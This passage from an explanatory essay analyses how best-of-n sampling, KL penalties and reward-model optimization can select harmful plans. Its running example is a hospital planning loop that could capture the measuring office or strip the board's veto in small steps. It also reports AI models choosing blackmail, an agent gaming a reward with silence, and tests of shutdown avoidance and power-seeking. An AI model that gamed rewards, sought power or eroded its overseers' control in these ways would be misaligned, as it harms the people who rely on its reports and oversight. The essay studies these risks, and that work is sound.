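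Suppose every ordinary plan has a forecast of 47 minutes, the takeover has a forecast of 6, and the penalty is 3.36 minutes of waiting per nat. The takeover's 41-minute lead makes it about 200,000 times likelier relative to the ordinary plans, which gives it the 16.5% probability. If its forecast were 46 minutes, the factor would be only 1.35. A KL penalty raises the probability of a plan with a slight edge less than best-of-16 does, but it offers little protection against a plan with a very large forecast advantage. Capturing the measuring office would give the takeover such an advantage.

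### Imitating people who would never do it

Even if KL divergence measures distance from the model well, the model only imitates people, and the group's trust is in its managers. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the policy is still infinitely far from the people. Suppose no manager would ever remove the veto, but the imitator proposes removing it once in a million samples. A policy that copies the imitator exactly will propose it just as often, so its KL divergence from the managers is infinite.

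Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's past behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Take any program that fits the record so far. Add instructions to pursue the highest possible reward once some specific event happens for the first time.
2. Until that event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can tell them apart.
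3. The added instructions make the program longer by some number of bits, B, so it keeps at least 2^−B of the original's weight.
4. After the event, an agent can follow the altered program at a total KL cost limited by B, however long it goes on acting.

More training data only removes events from the list of things that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

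If B were 20 bits, which is very short for such a program, the imitator would give the altered behavior a share of about one in a million. An agent with a total KL budget of 14 nats could follow it all the time, but best-of-16 would follow it at most 0.0015% of the time on any one choice. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about KL budgets. For best-of-n, the concern is the size of p, because the relevant p is the imitator's, and an imitator that doesn't know what people would do in a new situation must leave some probability on things they would never do.

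Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that played a teacher, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent's reward was a separate model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

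With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget to produce silence and partly succeeded. Most of the nats went on the first few turns, and continuing the silence after that took very few. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89%.

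Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so they think the agent moved further from real teachers than its budget suggests.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The silence was simple and easy to reach, as the theorem would predict, but Cohen and colleagues say they didn't verify that the highest-reward behavior is generally simple, and that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. Their explanation of the result is fairly reassuring about taking the best of a few samples, because they say such behaviors are unlikely to appear when someone samples directly from the imitator, and that the agent gets them by seeking them out. If the unmodified model produced a silent teacher once in 22,000 conversations, best-of-16 would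 return one at most about 0.07% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. For each action, it takes the *lowest* probability given by any of the explanations that still fit the record reasonably well, and it uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, the policy then gives no action more probability than the trusted people would. When that holds, best-of-n sampling from this policy is at most n times as likely as those people to choose a harmful plan. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a policy. It would also sometimes ask for help instead of producing a plan, though Cohen and colleagues argue that these requests would become rare over time.

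### How small is p?

The reassuring figures in the np table all depend on a small p, and p depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes asking a language model to continue text by "a good person" who wants to accomplish some task. The model may instead write as someone who only believes he is good. Asking for someone who is also "extremely capable" produces better plans but raises the odds of a bad one, such as a biologist's invention that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. With many samples, according to the post, the model might write as a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a very good biologist.

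Asking for success in the prompt also selects among plans. Suppose one in 100 of the model's plans would halve the waiting time, and the prompt asks for a plan that does. If the model responds perfectly, it samples as if from that 1%, so each of those plans becomes 100 times more likely. Taking the best of 16 samples multiplies that by up to 16, for a limit of 1,600. A takeover plan that would halve the waiting time and originally came up once in a million samples could then be chosen up to 0.16% of the time, from only 16 samples.

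Training has the same effect before the group writes any prompt. Reinforcement learning to produce plans that people rate highly moves a model away from the text that people wrote. The np bound covers only the sampling done after training, so it uses the trained model's p, which may be much higher for a model trained to succeed at tasks than for one trained only to imitate.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer built from a language model is more dangerous to exactly the extent that it is more capable. The gain in optimization grows with the logarithm of n, while the safety guarantee weakens in proportion to n. One reply objected that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, and that the tradeoff from filtering matters less than whether the training distribution was safe. The reply seems right about the relative sizes,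 since sixteen samples can raise the risk by a factor of 16 at most, whereas a change of model or prompt can raise p by a factor of thousands.

In the blackmail tests described earlier, some models chose blackmail in over 90% of runs. Taking fewer samples can't make such a model safe, since even a single sample would usually be harmful. Several recent models chose blackmail in at most 1% of runs, but at a rate of 1%, the best of 16 samples could still be blackmail about 15% of the time if blackmail scored highest. The chance of a harmful sample is presumably far lower for an ordinary question about waiting times, but the tests show how much that chance can change with the situation.

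### Testing for a rare plan

Sampling many plans and checking them gives only a rough estimate of p, the probability that a sampled plan is harmful. If none of 100 plans is harmful, p could still be 3%, because a model with that p would produce 100 harmless plans about 5% of the time. Best-of-16 could then adopt a harmful plan about 38% of the time.

The group would have to find about 300n clean plans in a row to be 95% confident that best-of-n adopts a harmful plan no more than 1% of the time. That is 4,800 plans for best-of-16, which a determined hospital group could manage, and 300 million for the best of a million. Confirming directly that p is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean plans. These figures apply to one prompt and one version of the model.

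*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rarer events with fewer tests. It defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled output shows a given behavior. When the behavior is proposing a harmful plan, this is p. Even if no output in a test is harmful, some prompts are more likely than others to produce one. The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities found in the test, transforms them so that the extremes should fall roughly on a straight line, and extends the line to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

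For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many outputs matches a specific harmful text. This is the calculation in the first three steps of the np bound, except that each output comes from a different prompt. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20, so a group using them would want a large margin.

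They also tested power-seeking. A language model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, along with multiple-choice questions that offered one ordinary action and one bad one. The bad actions included gaining power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no test instructions had raised that probability above 50%, the average error was 0.14.

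The harm from selection also depends on how p varies across prompts. Suppose p averages one in 10,000 over all the questions a hospital group asks. If every question has that p, best-of-16 raises the risk to 0.16% per question. If instead one question in 10,000 always produces harmful plans and the others never do, the average risk is 0.01% per question whether the group draws 1 sample or 16, so drawing fewer samples doesn't help. A test that reports only the average p can't distinguish the two cases. Jones and colleagues say that risk is often concentrated in the worst prompts.

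Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts people will actually use, and they checked it only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They also warn that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it writes freely. The hospital group would also need a way to recognize a harmful plan among thousands. For chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues could search the outputs for the word "bleach", but a keyword search would not find a staffing contract whose penalty clause leaves the board unable to cancel it.

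## How forecast errors grow with the number of candidates

Even if all 16 sampled plans are harmless, the hospital group should expect the plan with the best forecast to do worse than predicted. A plan usually gets the best forecast partly because it is good and partly because the predictor overestimated it. The more plans the predictor scores, the larger its biggest overestimate is likely to be.

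### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. *Unbiased* here means that for any given option, errors in the two directions balance out. The argument compares the winner with the option that is truly best:

1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, or it would not have won.
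2. The winner's true value is no higher than the truly best option's.
3. The winner's estimate therefore overstates its value by at least as much as the truly best option's estimate overstates its own.
4. The errors have no influence on which option is truly best, so its overstatement averages zero. The winner's overstatement therefore averages zero or more.

Suppose three plans are equally good and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest forecast will overstate its plan's value by 0.85 on average. If one standard deviation is 4 minutes of waiting, the average overstatement is 3.4 minutes.

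The curse weakens when the options differ more in true value, because a truly better plan can look best without a large forecast error in its favor. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the best-looking plan is truly the best 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. A consultant noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to their simulation and published the larger numbers in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

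When the plans are equally good, the average disappointment rises from 0.85 standard deviations for three plans to 1.77 for 16, 3.25 for 1,024 and 4.86 for a million. It grows slowly, roughly as the square root of log n for n plans, and only if the extra plans have a real chance of being chosen. Adding gibberish has no effect if the predictor reliably scores it badly.

### What the best of 16 promises and delivers

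In practice, plans differ in quality and forecasts contain errors. Suppose each sampled plan has a true value V and an error X, drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor outputs only the score U = V + X.

1. The score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50.
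3. V and X have the same distribution and count equally toward the score. For any given score, each therefore accounts for half of it on average.
4. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.25.

| Samples | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with error-free forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,024 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 3.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

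Suppose a hospital's average sampled plan gives a 55-minute wait, and the plans' true waits and forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The best-looking of 16 plans would have a forecast of about 45 minutes and an actual wait of about 50. The best-looking of a million would have a forecast of about 27 minutes and an actual wait of about 41. The larger search increases the forecast error from about 5 minutes to about 14, but patients still wait less.

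Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions. The real share of the winning plan's apparent advantage equals the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score. If the forecast errors were three times as large as the real differences between plans, only a tenth of the advantage would be real.

Once the group knows this share, it can correct its expectations. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward a typical value. If every forecast is equally reliable, every plan's advantage shrinks by the same proportion, so the group gets a more realistic forecast but picks the same plan. The choice changes only if some forecasts are less reliable than others.

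Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an extreme example in *Embedded Agency* of how much correcting scores for noise can help. The true value has a variance of 1, and the score is always either 10 too high or 10 too low. If the score is 9.2, the true value must be −0.8 or 19.2. Since 19.2 is practically impossible, the true value is almost certainly −0.8, and the correction removes almost all of the noise. They add that the correction is often too hard to compute and is trustworthy only if its assumptions fit the real world.

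### When more selection lowers the true value

In the example with normal errors, more candidates always help, but in experiments they sometimes hurt. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which more selection on the *proxy score* (the number the system ranks by) lowers the *true value* (what its users want).

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this in language models. They worked with *reward models*, which score a model's answers by how much people would like them. Measuring true value with human judges would have taken an enormous number of judgments, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in place of the humans. They called it the gold model. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They set aside 10% of the 100,000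 comparisons for testing.

A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote answers to a wide range of prompts, and best-of-n picked the answer that the proxy scored highest. The gold model's score for that answer showed how much the selection had really helped. Gao and colleagues shifted both scores so that unselected answers averaged zero.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. This suggests that the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people and that results for single prompts are erratic.

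Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on n. The average gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement is lost. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples and found that the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to data already collected.

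According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. If α is 4 times β (an invented ratio), the peak is at 4 nats, or about 147 samples. Best-of-16 then gets 90% of the peak gain, best-of-1,024 gets 95% and the best of a million gets 38%. At about 24 million samples, the winner is on average no better than a single unselected answer. The curve is flat around its peak, so stopping a little early reduces the gain only slightly.

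For reinforcement learning the curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and more before the score began to fall. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, although the gold score peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

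Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined more slowly. β changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Answers written by a 6-billion-parameter model started out better, but selection improved them less, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

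Normally distributed errors that are independent of true value cannot explain the decline in the gold score. They reduce each gain by a fixed proportion, so the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

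Demski and Garrabrant call this *extremal Goodhart*, one of four ways in which selecting on a measure can make it unreliable. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to fail once people use it as a target. The optimizer's curse is the mildest of the four. They warn that extremal Goodhart can appear with little notice, because weak selection may never leave the range in which the measure works.

Optimizing a proxy too far can make results worse even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones people had written. The models' win rate rose and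 then fell as their KL divergence from the starting model increased. Models that could move far from their starting point often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about equally well.

### Asking several predictors

One way to catch a lucky error is to ask another predictor that might not share it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy models on the same data, with different random starting points and the data in a different order. They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

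- the average;
- the lowest of the five;
- the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance between the five scores.

Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Since human judges often disagree, they also ran the experiment with 25% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The largest best-of-n run drew 12,500 answers per prompt.

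Best-of-n showed no overoptimization with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did with the plain average when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

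The group could do something similar with five predictors. In this example the forecasts, in minutes, are invented:

| Plan | Five forecasts | Average | Worst forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second triage desk | 46, 47, 47, 47, 48 | 47 | 48 |
| Unusual booking system | 37, 38, 39, 40, 61 | 43 | 61 |
| Takeover of the measuring office | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.2 | 7 |

If the list contains only the first two plans, ranking them by average forecast selects the booking system, and ranking them by worst forecast selects the triage desk. The triage desk is the right choice if four predictors have made a mistake that the fifth avoided. But if the takeover is also on the list, both rules select it, because the predictors all correctly predict what will happen to the published figure.

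Even for ordinary mistakes, an ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different ones. Coste and colleagues' rule of taking the lowest score protects against overrating an answer if at least one member does not overrate it. Five models trained on the same records may all be wrong about a kind of plan that those records don't cover.

### How many candidates the data can support

A predictor that has learned from many examples should be able to choose reliably from a longer list. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, proposed a formula for this. Performance improves in proportion to

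√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL budget. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. The designer has to choose which responses to compare before knowing the prompt or the values. The upper limit on the gain comes from two separate arguments:

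1. **The KL budget.** An inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. The best choice of t makes this σ√(2K). For best-of-16, K is 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92σ, while error-free selection actually gains 1.77σ.
2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The proxy knows nothing useful about the others. Choosing among the relevant ones gains at most about σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

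They also construct a proxy whose gain is within a constant factor of the limit. It uses its comparisons to fully rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies built from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used the gold model to compare the responses in pairs, which produced 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n that gave each proxy its highest gold score.

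The peak gain was close to linear in √log M. A straight line explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the gold model's choices. It fitted far better than lines based on M or √M. For the smallest proxies, however, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so those results don't distinguish between the two. These fits also don't test the other half of the formula, because they compare peak gains across M, not gains across K.

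Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K misses possible gains, and a larger K risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as much relevant data justifies at most about ten times as many candidates.

The formula does not give a safe n, though. Suppose M is 100,000 and one response in 100 is relevant. The upper limit on the gain then stops rising at about 5,400 candidates, but the gain guaranteed by the constructed proxy stops rising at about 11. Constant factors that look minor in K make a very large difference in n. The practical way to choose n is to try several values, as in the experiments, and check the winners against a better judge of true value. A hospital group would have to try out plans to make that check.

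The gains themselves rise very slowly with data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

Their theory also differs from the experiments beyond the useful n. The proxy in the theory scores each response at its average true value given the data, so its forecasts already correct for luck. Using such a proxy to choose from more candidates can stop raising the average true value but cannot lower it. The average can fall only if the proxy is overconfident about some responses, as trained reward models evidently are.

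### Light tails and heavy tails

Whether extra candidates help also depends on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) times that chance grows without limit for every positive t. Other distributions, such as the normal, are *light-tailed*. Incomes are usually modeled with a heavy tail, since a few people earn thousands of times the typical income.

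A plan's score is its true value plus the forecast error. If both are light-tailed, the most likely explanation for a very high score is usually that both were fairly high. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is a very large error in the forecast for an ordinary plan.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model selection as accepting only actions whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the true value has no upper bound, and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail, the average true value of the accepted actions rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than the true value's, the average falls back to that of an unselected action.

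A modified version of the earlier example shows how quickly this can happen. The true value is still standard normal, but the error is now found by subtracting 2 from a random number that exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1). Subtracting 2 keeps the average error at zero.

| Samples | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with normal error, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
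| 16 | 5.5 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 1,024 | 55 | 0.08 | 2.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,770 | 0.003 | 3.44 |

The true value of the chosen plan peaks at about 0.74 with around eight samples. After that, each extra sample is more likely to add a large forecast error than a better plan. With a million samples, the chosen plan is no better than one drawn at random.

Limiting KL divergence from the base model doesn't solve the problem when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence. Such a policy raises the chance of scores above a large threshold t to about c/t, for a constant c, which adds at least c to the average score. The KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, because in a heavy tail the base model's chance of such scores falls slowly. If the true value is light-tailed, its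 average ends up no higher than the base model's.

In the cases so far, the worst result is an average plan. For a large n to make the winners worse than a random sample, the largest errors have to occur on bad plans. Kwa and colleagues think this explains the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes may have features that people dislike. Whether errors are independent of quality matters even when the tails are light. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad actions, while mediocre actions have normally distributed errors with mean zero. As the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted actions are mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores.

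They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings and the larger model's scores for the written texts looked close to normally distributed. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Kwa and colleagues next searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that the scores are light-tailed, but the researchers could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues consider them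 strong evidence of it.

These experiments did not test a model that forecasts hospital waits. Such a forecast cannot go below 0 minutes, which limits the errors. But with an average wait of 55 minutes and a typical error of 4, that limit is about 14 standard deviations away, so extreme errors could still decide the ranking. The group could cap the scores, for instance by treating every forecast below 35 minutes as 35. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the drawback of caps with a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards has no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

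### Forecast error and power-seeking are different failures

None of these experiments measured power-seeking. The proxy's choice of a tornado as the answer to a riddle was a mistake about the quality of a text, and it gave nobody control over anything. Gao and colleagues say they did not expect their models to be capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

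Taking over the measuring office is the opposite case, a harmful plan with an accurate forecast. Removing the board's veto can also shorten the actual wait a little, and an accurate forecast will include that reduction.

Better forecasts can make power-seeking choices *more* likely. Suppose one in 100 of the language model's plans removes the veto, which really does shorten the wait by 1 minute. These plans are otherwise like the rest, with the same 4-minute spreads in quality and forecast error as before. The plan with the best forecast out of 16 removes the veto about 1.4% of the time, and the best out of a million about 2.3%. With a predictor that makes no errors, the figures rise to about 1.5% and 3.2%, because forecast errors no longer hide part of the advantage of removing the veto.

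Overoptimization and power-seeking can also coincide, when the plans that gain power are the ones the predictor overrates. That is plausible, because few hospitals have ever abolished their board's veto, so the predictor has few records to learn from and its errors on such plans are probably larger. Suppose now that removing the veto brings no real benefit, but that forecasts for these plans have errors with a standard deviation of 12 minutes instead of 4:

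- With 16 samples, the winner removes the veto between 3% and 4% of the time.
- With a million samples, the winner almost always removes the veto. There are about 10,000 such plans, and the best of their forecasts is about 6 minutes. The actual wait is about 50 minutes.

The best of 16 ordinary plans would have delivered fifty minutes and left the board in charge. Both error distributions are normal, so this result doesn't require heavy tails. A few plans with much less reliable forecasts are enough to produce it.

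If the group knew which forecasts were unreliable, it could correct for them. An ordinary plan's forecast advantage would shrink to half its size, and a veto-removing plan's to a tenth. The best ordinary plan among the million would then rank first. Disagreement among several predictors is one practical sign that a forecast is unreliable. The correction removes only the part of an advantage that comes from forecast error and leaves any real advantage.

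Demski and Garrabrant suggest a more general reason to expect an overlap. They argue that typical actions don't involve manipulation, while options that score extremely well on a proxy tend to be outliers that manipulate people or seize the source of the score. They also argue that a large enough search space is bound to contain strategies that work against the searcher. They didn't measure how often such options reach the top of a ranking.

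The experiments with gold models don't measure this. To measure it, researchers would have to sample realistic plans, label the ones that gain power, score them all with a conditional predictor, and record how the share of power-gaining winners changes with n. The gold score alone would not be enough, because a plan that removes the veto and really does shorten the wait would raise that score.

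## Many small choices in a row

So far the hospital group has used its loop once, to choose a plan for the whole year. Suppose it instead runs the loop every Monday for 30 weeks. Each week the managers write two options, and the computer adopts the one with the better forecast of the year's average wait. Nobody reads more than two options at a time, but over 30 weeks there are 2^30 possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion.

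Four of the weekly options might be these:

- In week 3, the operations office may publish waiting times without the measuring office's review, which saves four days.
- In week 9, the board may meet every quarter instead of every month, which gives managers more time on the wards.
- In week 14, managers may sign contracts of up to £5 million without the board's approval, so that urgent repairs don't have to wait.
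- In week 22, the group may sign a three-year staffing contract worth £4.9 million, with a large penalty for leaving early.

A careful manager could approve each of these. Together they commit the group to a contract that the board hears about only when it can no longer afford to cancel, and they put the office that wants good figures in charge of publishing them. Someone choosing by coin toss every week would adopt all four one time in 16. The managers understood the 60 options they wrote, but they did not write the sequence those options formed, and checking every possible sequence would mean reading a billion.

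The count is much larger if the loop can respond to events. Suppose one of two things happens after each choice, such as a flu outbreak or a quiet week. The number of policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in every situation, then has about 323 million digits.

The theorems on power-seeking compare the outcomes a system can reach, however few actions it has at each step. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game that Turner and Tadepalli analyzed, the player has five possible moves at each step, which make about 10^699 sequences over 1,000 steps. A rule that picks the best final screen will leave the first room for most permutations of its goal.

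A sequence of choices, however long, can do only what its steps allow. For example, no sequence of legal chess moves can stop someone from unplugging the computer. If no weekly option affected the board, the contracts or the published figures, the billion sequences would pose little danger to the board.

### What a forecast assumes about later weeks

The best of a billion sequences matters only if the loop can find it, and with two options a week the loop requests just 60 forecasts. Whether 60 are enough depends on what the predictor assumes about the weeks still to come. Suppose it correctly anticipates what the loop itself will choose:

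1. In week 30, the loop takes whichever of the last two options has the better forecast.
2. In week 29, an accurate forecast for each option already includes the better week-30 option that will follow it. The loop therefore takes the option that leads to the best two-week ending.
3. The same reasoning applies to week 28 and every week before it. The choice in week 1 is therefore the first step of the best sequence of all.

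Sixty forecasts then give the same result as a search through a billion sequences. The search now happens inside the predictor, which has to work out the loop's later choices before it can forecast the result of the first one.

Suppose instead the predictor assumes that the managers will run the later weeks as they always have. The loop then picks the single step that works best when followed by ordinary management. It would not change the contract rules in week 14 for the sake of a contract in week 22, but it might still adopt all four options above, because each saves somebody time right away.

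Training on records from other hospitals would push a predictor toward the second assumption, because ordinary managers made the later decisions in those records. After a few years, though, the group's own records would show what happens when the loop makes every decision. A predictor trained on those would move toward the first assumption without anyone deciding that it should.

### Ten steps, each proposed one time in ten

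Suppose that a language model proposes the weekly options, and that the group can disarm the board only by taking ten particular steps in ten consecutive weeks. Once the earlier steps have happened, the model proposes the next one 10% of the time. Without selection, all ten happen with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

If the computer samples 16 complete ten-week plans and adopts the best, the np bound limits the chance of the harmful sequence to 16 in ten billion, which is less than two in a billion. If the computer instead samples 16 options every week and adopts the best each time, the calculation is different:

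1. The chance that none of the 16 options is the required step is 0.9^16, or 18.5%.
2. The required step is therefore available with probability 81.5%.
3. If the loop takes the step whenever it is available, all ten happen with probability 0.815^10, or about 13%.

The two methods produce the same amount of text, since 16 plans of ten steps contain 160 steps. They differ in when the selection happens.

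| Samples | Best of n complete plans (at most) | Best of n at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 in a billion | 0.1 in a billion |
| 2 | 0.2 in a billion | 61 in a billion |
| 4 | 0.4 in a billion | 23 in a million |
| 8 | 0.8 in a billion | 0.36% |
| 16 | 1.6 in a billion | 13% |
| 32 | 3.2 in a billion | 70% |

Best-of-16 can make any one step up to 16 times as likely, so over ten steps it can make a sequence up to 16^10, or about a trillion, times as likely. That is more than enough to make a sequence with a one in ten billion chance certain, so the density-ratio limit no longer offers any protection. The KL divergences of the steps add up to as much as 18.4 nats over the ten weeks. A single round of best-of-n would need about 250 million complete plans to reach the same total.

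The risk of a harm that needs only one step grows much more slowly. If a single option does the damage and the model proposes it once in a million samples, a system that picks the best of 16 samples each week for 30 weeks will adopt it with probability at most 30 × 16 in a million, or about 0.05%.

### When the score favors every step

The 13% figure requires the harmful step to have the highest score of the 16 options every time it appears, starting with the first. Suppose the first nine steps bring no benefit by themselves, and the tenth completes a takeover that cuts the forecast from 47 minutes to 6. How far ahead a required step then ranks depends on what the predictor expects to follow it:

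| Required step | Lead in the forecast if later options are ordinary samples | Lead if best-of-16 chooses the later options |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00000004 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Sixth | 0.004 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Ninth | 4.1 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Tenth | 41 minutes | 41 minutes |

If the ordinary options for one week differ by about a minute, the leads in the middle column are large enough to determine only the last two choices. The loop takes each of the first eight steps no more often than the model proposes it, and the whole sequence happens about 7 times in a billion. With the leads in the right-hand column, the required step should win nearly every time it is among the samples, which gives the 13%. Both results use the same options, samples and argmax.

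The score could favor all ten steps even if the predictor doesn't look far ahead. Each step might shorten the wait a little by itself, perhaps because it removes reviews or approvals that take time. A predictor that looked only one week ahead would then rank every one of them first. In a hospital this seems more likely than long-range foresight, because it doesn't require an unusual predictor.

The source also has to keep proposing the steps. A language model that reads the first nine might refuse to write the tenth, or it might continue the pattern and propose the tenth more often. If one of the ten steps had a 1% chance of being proposed instead of 10%, the overall probability would fall from 13% to about 2%. If the model never proposed that step, the overall probability would be zero.

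However, the example assumes strict timing. If the ten steps could happen in order at any time over 30 weeks, ordinary sampling would complete them about once in 2,200 tries. Choosing the best of 16 complete 30-week plans would complete them at most 0.7% of the time, while choosing the best of 16 candidates every week would almost certainly complete them if the score favored them throughout.

### Why engineers select at every step

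People who build language models want this effect because it works for good steps too. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes a text made of many parts, each either good or bad. If half the parts are good under the base distribution, taking the best of four samples for every part makes 94% of them good, however long the text is. Sampling complete texts of 100 parts instead would take about 65 million billion samples, on average, to get one with at least 90 good parts. The paper proves that the number of complete samples needed for a given gain grows exponentially with length.

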